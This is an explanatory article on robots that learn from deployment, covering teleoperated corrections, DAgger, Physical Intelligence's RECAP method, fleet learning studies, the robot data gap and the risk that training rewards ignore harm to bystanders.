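# Robots that learn from deployment: where it is safe, and where care is needed

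## What does it mean for a robot to learn from deployment?

Robots learn from deployment when developers put them to work before they are fully reliable and use what happens on the job to improve them. For example, a robot making coffee in an office might grip a cup too high and drop it. A person watching through the robot's cameras then takes over the controls and uses the robot to pick up the cup and finish the drink. The robot's computer records the camera images and the position of every joint throughout, including during the bad grasp and the person's correction. Engineers add this recording to the training data for the next version of the software, which should make the robot drop fewer cups.

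The cup is an invented example of a real procedure. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds general-purpose software for robots, had an expert take over an espresso-making robot when it made mistakes. The company trained the software on those corrections and on the robot's own good and bad attempts. Its paper *π∗0.6* (2025) reports that this training more than doubled both the robot's success rate and the number of drinks it finished per hour.

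Learning from deployment improves a robot's policy, the learned program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots that pool their records, writes the policy as π(A | o, g), where o is the observation (camera images and joint positions), g is the instruction, and A is a short sequence of movements. Given o and g, the policy makes some sequences more probable than others, and the robot carries one out.

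Many of the newest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at UC Berkeley, explained the design to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Engineers start with a language model, then add one part that processes images and another that produces continuous motor commands. The language model provides a good deal of general knowledge from the internet, such as what a sponge is and where it belongs, but no record of how a gripper should squeeze one.

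That knowledge has mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot, often from far away. The operator moves the robot through a task repeatedly while a computer records the images and joint positions. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the model then predicts the next movement at each point in the recording, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. Once a robot acts on its own, a person can also use teleoperation to intervene, which means taking over or correcting the robot. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), Levine said that people sometimes correct the company's robots by voice instead, for instance by telling one to put a plate in the drying rack and not in the dishwasher. They take over the arms when the failure is physical.

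Interventions matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it encounters in use. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg compared it to target practice. Someone who has hit many points on a target can usually hit a new point among them, but that practice helps little if the target moves 20 yards to the left. A robot's own mistakes can also cause the shift. If it misses a grasp slightly, the scene no longer quite matches anything in the demonstrations, and a second, larger mistake becomes more likely. Physical Intelligence says these compounding errors are why a robot that has only copied demonstrations often reaches a 50% success rate quickly but remains far from succeeding every time. A correction that begins where the robot has just gone wrong supplies an example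 that the original demonstrations lacked.

### Three arrangements that people confuse

People use "learns on the job" to describe robots whose software changes at different times, and some whose software doesn't change at all.

Most working robots have frozen software. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them single-purpose machines that repeat tasks such as painting cars or assembling circuit boards. A learned policy can be frozen too, if the developer doesn't update it after installing it. Even if a person rescues such a robot from the same mistake every day for a year, its software will not change.

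Under periodic updates, a fleet of robots sends records of its work to the developer, who trains a new version of the policy elsewhere and later sends it to the robots. The policy stays fixed between updates. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the routine that the company found across quite different customers. Each one trains a model on demonstrations and tries it on a robot, and the mistakes it makes there show which data to gather next. One firm with robots at its own customers' sites told Physical Intelligence that each new generation of the model had clearly improved reliability and throughput, and that the latest had also left the remote team that handles interventions less tired.

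The policy can also change while the robot works. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a two-armed robot had to slide a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and, in another task, pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The researchers trained a large VLA on a small set of demonstrations, then froze it and added a second policy that corrects its movements. A scaling factor controls the size of the corrections. When the robot got stuck, a supervisor guided it through using a pair of arms linked to its own, and the second policy learned from that guidance during the same session while the VLA stayed frozen.

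In robot fleets, periodic updates and learning at work are hard to separate. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the usual cycle of collecting data, training and deploying too slow to correct for distribution shift. Their 16 robots instead restocked groceries, brewed tea and mixed cocktails while a central system trained on the incoming records and sent updated policies back to the fleet. The improvement typically took only a few hours of robot work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots on the same task can run different versions of the policy at once. After the initial training in that study, people no longer demonstrated corrections. They marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, and the policy learned from the fleet's own successful movements.

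The interval between updates affects safety because testing takes time. A developer who releases a new version every few months can test each version before any customer's robot runs it. When new versions arrive throughout the day, the version people watched in the morning may no longer be running by the afternoon.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Developers want deployment data partly because it is realistic and partly because they have so little data of any other kind. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, measured this gap as the ratio between the data used to train a large vision-language model and the data in the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025. A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train the model, while the robot dataset held about one year of recordings.

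A rough check gives the same order of magnitude. According to Potter, the biggest models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At the common ratio of four tokens to three words, twenty trillion tokens make about 15 trillion English words. Someone who read 240 words a minute, day and night, would finish about 126 million words a year and need about 119,000 years to read them all. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for its first model, which is a little over one year of continuous recording.

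Goldberg added that, at current rates of data collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. That remark is best read as a provocation, since the rate can rise. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* replies that larger fleets shorten the wait, and 100,000 robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in one year.

The size of the gap is also in dispute. Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told a Shanghai forum in July 2026 that robot data falls short of language data by a factor of 10,000 or more, as Dong Jing (董静) reported in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. Yao guessed that robots able to do common tasks out of the box would take around 100 million hours of data (about 11,400 years). Levine told Patel in 2025 that his company's data fell short of the datasets for training models on images and text by a factor of between 10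 and 100. He was counting something different, and he warned that any such count is shaky, because one moment of robot data looks much like the next and an hour may contain little new information.

How much data a robot needs is even less certain. Goldberg expects it to need more than language does. He told Rodriguez that a sentence is a single string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words, while a hand with fingers has around 20 separate directions of movement, and the number of possible motions grows exponentially with each one. Levine says that nobody knows, and that it is more useful to ask how much data a robot needs before it can start doing paid work and collecting the rest. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on November 30, in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, that the founders of Dexory, which makes a 60-foot warehouse robot, still saw lack of data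 as the reason physical AI trails chatbots.

Goldberg found the other ways to fill the gap inadequate. Eight hours of teleoperation give only eight hours of data, he told The Robot Report (*Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but the videos contain no motor commands, and software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from a flat image. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for handling objects, where friction and tiny deformations determine the result and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass.

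Goldberg's own proposal is to engineer robots until they are useful and then let them gather data as they work. Developers would choose jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same, such as sorting parcels. They would combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses separate modules for planning motions, filtering signals and so on, so that engineers can test and replace each one individually. Customers would pay for the work, and the robots would collect data while doing it. His examples are Waymo's robotaxis and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded whose machines sort parcels in warehouses and postal facilities. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data.

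Twenty-two years of data is far more than the largest dataset Goldberg had found for general-purpose robots, so deployment clearly works as a way to collect data. But it is a tiny fraction of his 100,000-year target. At Ambi's average pace, recording that much would take about 18,000 years, so the proposal depends on many more robots doing many more kinds of work. Goldberg expects skills to transfer to similar tasks, and says Ambi's sorting data helped its machines learn to stack. It is harder to say whether handling parcels teaches a robot anything about laundry, and some researchers doubt that deployment data is as useful as its collectors hope.

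### The flywheel

Developers call this loop a data flywheel. Deployed robots gather data, the data improves the policy, and the better policy is ready for wider deployment. Levine's version begins with one narrow task. The narrower the task, he told Patel in 2025, the sooner a robot can do it for people who want it done. A robot might first make the coffee and, years later, run the coffee shop. In the early stages a person works alongside the robot, and Levine thinks the pair will do much better than either alone. The person has a reason to help because they want the job finished, and that help can become training data. Levine's median estimate at the time was five years until a robot could run a household by itself.

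Much of Levine's optimism rests on the kind of mistake a robot makes. A badly folded shirt is easy to notice and refold, and the robot that refolds it both finishes the job and gains an example. A driver often gets no second try. Many parents would therefore let a child wash the dishes alone but want an adult in the car while a teenager learns to drive. Levine allowed that some handling tasks are dangerous too. His argument also leaves out who is nearby. Hot coffee spilled in an empty kitchen only wets the floor, but the same spill could scald a toddler.

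By May 2026 the company had tried the idea on a small scale. Levine told Heater about a robot that folded boxes at a chocolate factory across the street and another that made lattes for staff who ordered by text message, and called both experiments. He thinks robots learn most from jobs they already do fairly well but sometimes fail at, in ways that they or a person can correct. The model may learn little from a very repetitive job after the first few hours. He expects each flywheel to help start the next as the model improves.

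Goldberg and Levine therefore agree that robots should start with a narrow range of work and widen it. They disagree about how to make the first robot good enough to put to work. Goldberg relies on conventional engineering, and Levine on one general model that many developers adapt. They also disagree about timing. In September 2025, Goldberg did not expect robot butlers or surgeons even within ten years. Both have companies built on their approaches. Goldberg's approach had the longer commercial record at that point, but by October 2026 a wheel loader running Physical Intelligence's software was filling dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab.

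### What robots can do now

The range of tasks on which robots can start learning from deployment depends on what they already do reliably. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey that the research group Epoch AI published in February, graded 14 tasks by how far the best robot for each had progressed.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In full commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
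| In pilot use | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

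Navigation is further along than handling objects because small errors matter less. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Handling objects is commercially viable in warehouses, where, unlike in homes, the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability there above 99%. The survey found that the main obstacle was transfer, which means working with new objects and in new places without extensive retraining, and that few demonstrations had tested it.

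Later results in 2026 were higher, especially in controlled settings. The policies in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials across five tasks, on robots that had contributed none of the training data. On one of those tasks, packaging phones, learning from 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. Yao reported 99.99% on an electronics production line. Success rates on household tasks have also risen, from a lower base. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges for humanoids, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, said he had badly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could do. Robots met the tests within months, although Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average success rate on them at about 52%. According to Salvador's *Physical AI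 takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), the humanoid maker Figure reported in September that its robots had completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes.

Even at the higher of these rates, a robot that works all day will fail many times. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements.

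## How does a deployed robot turn experience into better behaviour?

Each step in learning from deployment uses the output of the step before it, so a wrong label or a garbled record can affect how a whole fleet behaves.

### One turn of the loop

Learning from deployment starts when the robot acts. In Wang and colleagues' system, the policy produced about a second of movement at a time, then took in new images and produced the next sequence. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this fast loop, during which the policy stays fixed, from a slow loop in which experience changes the policy over hours to months. Mistakes enter the fast loop through distribution shift, when conditions differ from those the policy was trained on. New objects and new users can cause this, but the survey also lists worn hardware and drifting sensors, so a fixed policy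 can get worse as its robot ages.

The robot then sends its record of the attempt to a central computer. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the record of one attempt at packing a phone into its box covered about 3,500 moments and took up 1.58 gigabytes. Records can contain errors that no one notices. The policy in that study ran on remote computers, so if a robot's control program crashed and restarted, a movement that the policy had chosen for an old image could arrive late and be stored with a new one. No error message would appear, and the policy would train on the mismatched pair. The engineers therefore had the system tag each message with the program that had requested it and discard stale replies. This mattered in practice because, with 96 robots at work, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average.

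Next, someone judges the recorded attempt, usually labelling it just "success" or "failure". The label does not show when the attempt went wrong, and people often apply it a little late. To find the moment of failure, the software in the 96-robot study searched up to three seconds of images, skipping the last third of a second because the task might already have failed by then. The rule for success also affects what the policy learns. If the rule ignores which way a shirt collar faces, the policy will not learn which way it should face.

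Corrections that a person makes during the attempt also become part of the record, but people make mistakes too. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six teleoperators did the same five tasks as the robots and succeeded 16.7 percentage points less often than the finished policies. The gap was 25.8 points on a task that involved plugging in a charger. Physical Intelligence adds that taking over from the robot disrupts the work, that even experts correct unevenly, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

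Retraining uses the labelled records to produce new values for the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training on more data can make a policy worse. In the 96-robot study, policies trained on corrections from only one robot could perform worse on the three harder tasks than they had before, perhaps because they had adapted to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Retraining can also erase an old skill while adding a new one. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent the loss of abilities that matter for safety. Physical Intelligence limits drift by starting each round of training from its original general model rather than from the previous round's result.

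Finally, the new weights go back to the robots, but sending them more often does not always help. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that 16 robots learning to pack phones had a success rate of 86.7% when they received a new policy every 500 training steps, 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps, and 75.0% with updates every 100. Long intervals delay the use of better policies, while very short ones may leave too little experience with each version.

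### Why copying people is not enough

A robot trained only on demonstrations suffers from compounding errors. More demonstrations may not help, because a competent person rarely gets into the situations that follow a mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert encountered, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. The T is squared because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a first mistake can throw the robot off for up to T steps.

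The method that the paper proposes is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with a policy trained on demonstrations and then repeats a cycle:

1. Let the current policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.

The policy's own errors now determine which examples it gets. The bound on extra mistakes falls to about uTε, which grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. Here u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The table gives both bounds for an error rate of one in a thousand.

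| Steps in the task | Copying alone (T²ε) | DAgger, easy recovery (u = 1) | DAgger, slower recovery (u = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 400 | 160 | 0.4 | 2 |

These are worst cases, and most robots that copy people will do better than the figures in the second column. The comparison also slightly favours DAgger. Its ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies themselves reach, which are more varied than the expert's, so a low ε may be harder to achieve.

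The condition about recovery matters more for safety. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. If nobody can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The mathematical case for learning from corrections is therefore strongest for mistakes that are easy to reverse, like Levine's badly folded shirt.

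Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a controller trained only on a person's laps kept falling off. Extra laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller that copied it would get stuck against obstacles because it had no example of getting free.

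The original DAgger is awkward to use on robots because the expert has to give the right action at every moment while the policy stays in control. A person watching two robot arms can hardly say how they would have moved the fourteen joints. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) makes this easier by letting the supervisor decide when to take over and training the policy on those interventions.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, adding such interventions raised average success across the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. As the fleets grew, though, the gains levelled off on two tasks and partly reversed on a third, possibly because supervisors can only watch and help so many robots. The approach also makes little use of attempts in which nobody steps in, which make up most of a good robot's experience.

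### RECAP: learning from failures as well as successes

Physical Intelligence designed RECAP, the method behind its π∗0.6 model, to use those attempts too. RECAP is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards and not only by copying. The company starts with a VLA it has trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Engineers adapt the model to one task with further demonstrations, run it on the task, and have people label the attempts and sometimes intervene.

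They then train a second network, the value function, to estimate from the camera images how far the robot is from finishing. The reward behind it is simple. Every step costs one point, and an attempt that fails costs a large extra penalty. In an attempt that is going well, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left, and in one that is heading for failure it is much lower. (The software rescales these numbers to between −1 and 0, so that long and short tasks are comparable.)

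The value function makes it possible to grade individual movements and not just whole attempts. The grade is the advantage, which compares what happened over the next 50 steps with what the value function had expected:

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + (value afterwards) − (value before)

Suppose the robot is making coffee and the value function estimates that 400 steps remain. Fifty steps later, the estimate is 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first estimate. If it had fumbled the cup and the estimate had risen to 600, the advantage would have been −50 − 600 + 400 = −250.

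RECAP turns each advantage into a short piece of text. If the advantage is above a threshold, the training example includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both and learns which movements go with which label. When the robot is deployed, the software supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the better movements. Engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they set it so that only about 10% did, which favoured faster movements.

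Failures therefore stay in the training data. A failed attempt may include a good grasp before the error, and that grasp can receive a positive label. The error gets a negative label, so the policy learns to associate the error with a label it will not be given in deployment. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy copies only successful movements. The software searches successful attempts for moments similar to those before each failure, and the policy trains on these more often. Without this search, success at packing phones fell from 86.7% to 64.2%. Both studies suggest that failures are worth recording even when a robot should never repeat them.

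RECAP grades actions using its value function's estimates, except for human corrections, which it always labels as positive. Physical Intelligence says this is reasonable if experts always correct well. If they don't, the policy will learn from their mistakes as if they were good examples.

The company measured success and throughput (successful attempts per hour). The gains below are relative to the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task.

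| Task and time limit | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (200 seconds) | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by about 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts (500 seconds) | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled; failures fell by about half |
| Making a double espresso (200 seconds) | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled; failures fell by about half |
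| Folding, labelling and stacking boxes (600 seconds) | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after the second round |

A robot that improves from 80% to 90% success has halved its failures, but it succeeds only an eighth more often. Success ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round before it doubled.

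The engineers also tested whether RECAP could remove one bad habit. They laid out an orange T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. In longer demonstrations, one robot made espresso for 13 hours and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

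RECAP still relies on people to label attempts, reset the scene and step in, and it updates the policy only between batches of data.

### Learning while Deploying: training during the work

Wang and colleagues used 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy across eight tasks and received updates as they worked. Four tasks involved groceries: restocking shelves, returning misplaced items, loading a freezer with a door, and handling cartons in an open cooler. The other four, which took three to five minutes each, were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails, and packing shoes into a box. The fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of data in four hours of work.

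Before those four hours, the policy had already trained on 652.5 hours of recordings, more than ten times what the fleet added. About half were successful demonstrations. 188 hours were "play" data, in which operators deliberately explored ways a task could go wrong, and the rest came from earlier policies. Failures made up about a third of the total.

The method uses two networks to judge the robot's movements. The critic gives a sequence of movements in a given situation a score, Q, based on how likely the sequence is to lead to success. The other network predicts the value distribution, which is the spread of scores among the movements that robots have tried in such a situation.

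A spread holds information that an average loses. Say that robots have tried ten ways to pick up a wet glass, and the critic scores seven of them at 0.2 and three at 0.9. The average is 0.41, which describes none of the ten and hides the fact that a good grasp exists. The method picks a point high in the spread instead. At the 80% point of this example it reads 0.9, and at the 60% point it reads 0.2. The software chooses a higher point when the network is confident and a lower one when it is unsure, so that a few lucky results do not make a risky movement look good. The critic then trains towards this target:

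target = reward during this sequence + γ × (chosen point of the value distribution afterwards)

The factor γ is just below 1 and slightly discounts later success. The only reward is one point for completing the task, and the formula passes credit for it back to earlier movements. A finished pot of tea raises the score of the last pour, which raises the score of the movement before it, and so on back to handling the tea leaves. When the team replaced the distribution with a single number, the average score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

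The policy update uses the critic's scores to shift the odds:

new probability of a movement ∝ old probability × exp(Q/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the old probability comes from a fixed policy that has only imitated people. The new policy makes high-scoring movements more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, but stays close to what people demonstrated. The setting λ controls how far it can depart from the fixed policy. At the paper's value of 2, the probability of a movement that scores 0.9 rises by a factor of about 1.2 relative to one that scores 0.5. A policy of this type builds each movement from random numbers in several small refinements, and training through all of them at once is slow and unstable. The team therefore used Q-learning with Adjoint Matching, which works out a separate correction for each refinement.

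Human interventions go into the same data pool as everything else, and their reward depends on how the attempt ended. A clumsy correction can therefore receive a low score, whereas RECAP would label it as good.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, in the team's own version | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
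| New method, earlier recordings only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, after learning on the fleet | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

On the long tasks, about half of the improvement over imitation came from making better use of old recordings, and the rest came from the four hours of work. The robots also took an average of 24 seconds less per attempt. The comparison with RECAP should be treated with some caution because the team had to adapt the rival method to its own robots and apply it to eight tasks at once. Similar caution applies to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, where another adapted version of RECAP scored 75.0% at packing phones, below the 79.2% it started from.

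The 0.91 for the long tasks is an average of partial-credit scores, not a success rate. Evaluators divided each task into five to eight steps and gave 1 for a clean step, 0.5 for a step with a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a step that failed after several tries. Robots that fail at very different rates can get similar averages. A robot that always completed a six-step task with one retry would average 0.92. If a robot instead had an independent 91% chance of completing each step cleanly, and otherwise failed it, it would average 0.91 but get through only 57% of attempts without a failure. The overall 0.95 combines these partial-credit scores with the scores for the grocery tasks, where each attempt either succeeded or failed.

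The central computer sent new weights to the fleet every 50 training steps, and each robot loaded them between attempts. Half of the new policies arrived within 38 seconds.

### Where the tests took place, and what they counted

Despite its title, *Learning while Deploying* names no customer. Its grocery scenes imitate shops, with varied shelves, clutter and instructions, and trained evaluators scored the results. The trial was realistic, but it doesn't show how the method copes with shoppers. Physical Intelligence put one task to real use. It collected the box data where the robot was deployed, and a factory used the robot's boxes for packaging.

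Neither paper counted harmful failures, meaning failures that also injure someone, damage property or expose private information. The espresso test gave spilled coffee the same failure label as an attempt that ran out of time. Wang and colleagues gave one point for success and nothing for any other outcome. Neither reward formula includes contact with people, the force of a movement or the distance to a bystander (anyone nearby who did not choose to use the robot). A robot could therefore knock someone's hand aside while successfully making an espresso and still receive the full reward.

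RECAP's reward also penalises time taken, which pushes the robot to move faster. Physical Intelligence found that strengthening the preference for "positive" movements too much could make the robot overly aggressive, and kept that setting moderate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method "does not explicitly model execution safety".

People can still add some caution. An operator who takes over just before a spill gives the policy an example of how to avoid one. Developers can also use controls outside the policy to limit a robot's speed or stop it. But the outcome labels in both papers are the same for a failed attempt that leaves a cup unfilled and one that scalds someone.

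## Is the data worth the failures it takes to collect it?

When developers give every failure the same label, their training data doesn't record how much harm each one did. Whether a deployment is worthwhile depends on how much the robot learns there that it could not have learned elsewhere, and on how often its mistakes hurt someone. Jobs differ widely on both counts. A robot can learn from misreading a book's title or from dropping a pan of hot oil, but few people would want it to make the second mistake in their kitchen, because the oil could burn someone.

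### What robots have gained from real work

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment that taught a robot a good deal at very little risk. The robot, Scanford, spent two weeks checking the shelves of Stanford's East Asia Library. A full inventory there takes five librarians about nine months, so the library completes one only every 10 to 15 years.

Scanford is a robot arm on a wheeled base. It moved along each aisle in steps of 30 centimetres, and at every stop the arm raised a camera to each shelf in turn. A vision-language model read the titles and call numbers from the photographs. Most of the books were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and many had faded or damaged labels. At first the model identified only 32% of the books correctly.

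The library's catalogue meant that nobody had to label photographs by hand to train the model. Software compared the model's reading of each shelf with the catalogue entries for that part of the library and checked that the books came in the right order. It kept only the 5,019 of 8,232 photographs where the reading closely matched the catalogue. After training on them, the model identified 71.8% of the books in a separate test. Its score on difficult text outside the library also rose, from 24.8% to 46.6% on English images and from 30.8% to 38.0% on Chinese ones.

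In 40 hours of work the robot scanned 2,103 shelves, a job librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. People stepped in 26 times, for less than five minutes each, to put the robot back in the middle of the aisle. Twelve of those interventions came on one day, among unusually low shelves. A misread title did almost no harm, since the software could discard the photograph.

Scanford's movements did not improve, because engineers had programmed them in advance and only the reading model learned. Most of that model's gain came from the first hour and a half of data, and data from further shelves added little.

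The project worked largely because of the catalogue. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), data flywheels have done best where a robot can easily detect success and so label its own experience. Early projects concentrated on grasping because a robot can tell whether it is holding something. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum, points out in *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots* that working robots often get labels with almost no extra work. The customer's software already records which job the robot was doing, and engineers can match those records to the robot's video.

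Ambi Robotics, Goldberg's parcel-sorting company, trained its first robots to grasp in simulation, which made them good enough to sell. By January 2025, the robots had recorded more than 200,000 hours of work, including over a billion images. In *PRIME-1*, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg report that a model trained on 20 million of these images estimated depth with 19% less error than the company's previous best model, and predicted whether a grasp would succeed with 16% less error. When the team trained on public image collections instead, the depth error was 23% higher, so the recordings from the job contained something useful that the public images lacked. The team had used about a tenth of its data and saw no clear sign of the gains levelling off.

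Those figures come from stored test images, and a 16% cut in prediction error may not mean 16% fewer dropped parcels. Rocking Robots' *Ambi Robotics introduces AI skill suite for robots* reports a fleet total of more than 250,000 hours and the company's statement that reusing its software brought its stacking machine to market faster than the original sorter. Ambi now offers its skills for other firms' warehouse robots, and SiliconANGLE (2026) expects this to bring in still more data.

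Ambi's experience also shows that a business can tolerate many failures when each one is easy to fix. When a robot drops a package, someone usually just has to pick it up. If Goldberg's "few" dropped packages an hour means three, the robots would drop 600,000 packages in 200,000 hours of work.

### Why a reliable robot may have little left to learn

Sceptics doubt that results like these will lead to a general-purpose robot. It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that customers demand a success rate somewhere between 97% and 99.9% for most useful work, and that the easiest way to reach it is to narrow the task until little can vary. But the robot then rarely encounters anything new, so it collects little data that would help it with a different task.

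As a robot improves, it also has fewer failures to learn from. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails once every 100 tasks on average, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails once every 1,000. The essay's example is a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. Its success rate started at 90.2% and took about four months to reach 98%.

The essay also estimates how much there is to learn. It takes about 18 numbers to describe the position of a mobile robot with two arms, and six more for each object it might handle. With only ten possible values for each number, a scene with one object has 10²⁴ arrangements and a scene with five has 10⁴⁸. Most of these would never matter to a robot, but a machine that fits the same part at the same bench will see almost none of the ones that do, however many years it runs.

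The results from the library and the parcel depots partly support this. Scanford's gains levelled off within hours. Ambi's have continued, but mostly in parcel sorting, which its robots already do, and stacking parcels is a similar job. Deployment data is a proven way to make a robot better at its current job, and there is some evidence that it helps with closely related ones. It is still unknown whether many narrow deployments can together teach a robot to do almost anything. The essay's hopeful guess is that as more robots do more interesting things, their pooled data may be enough even if each deployment contributes little.

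It Can Think names homes as the most obvious exception to its argument, because they produce a steady supply of new situations. Companies such as Weave Robotics and 1X can also have a person take over remotely when a home robot gets stuck. But the same variety means a robot acts more often in situations that nobody has tested. In one afternoon it might come across a glass table, a sleeping cat and a saucepan with its handle over the edge of the stove. A recording of each would be valuable for training, but the robot has to act safely around them before it has had that training.

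A setting can be new to a robot without being dangerous, though. The library was full of text that the model could not read, but its wrong guesses harmed no one. Grannen and colleagues advise developers to choose messy settings and tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that people must constantly rescue the robot. For robots that handle objects, it would also be sensible to choose tasks where the likely mistakes would do little harm.

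### What developers can learn without customers

Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that deployment is a chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot must be useful before it can collect data at work but needs data to become useful. Developers therefore have to start with data from other sources, and it matters how useful a robot can become with that data alone.

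Simulation can't injure anyone, and it is fast. Figure says it obtained years' worth of walking practice in a few hours. Skild's simulated training produced a model that could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn its legs in half. Handling objects is harder to simulate. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail only when researchers rewarded partial progress. Learning took 50 hours and produced an awkward grip that would probably fail on a real hammer, partly because the simulator modelled friction badly. With 25 human demonstrations, the robot learned a better technique in about six hours.

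Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI have since tried to overcome such errors by generating robot movements in 94,200 varied simulated environments. The resulting model could do simple jobs with a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate, but the researchers did not attempt tasks with cloth, food or tight-fitting parts. A simulator also contains only the hazards that someone thought to include.

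Video of people doing housework shows real, messy rooms. In May 2026 a start-up called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore cap-mounted cameras, and it planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. No robot enters the home, so none can break anything there. The video still shows the inside of someone's apartment, which creates a privacy risk. It also doesn't record how hard the cleaner pressed or how a robot's gripper would have failed at the same task.

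Gloves and exoskeletons fitted with sensors record some of the missing detail about movement, and can force the wearer to move more like a robot. But, as in ordinary demonstrations, the person being recorded is competent, so the data contains few of the errors a robot would make. Brooks doubts that the data now collected from people wearing sensors will lead to useful results, and says no deployed robot has yet come from it.

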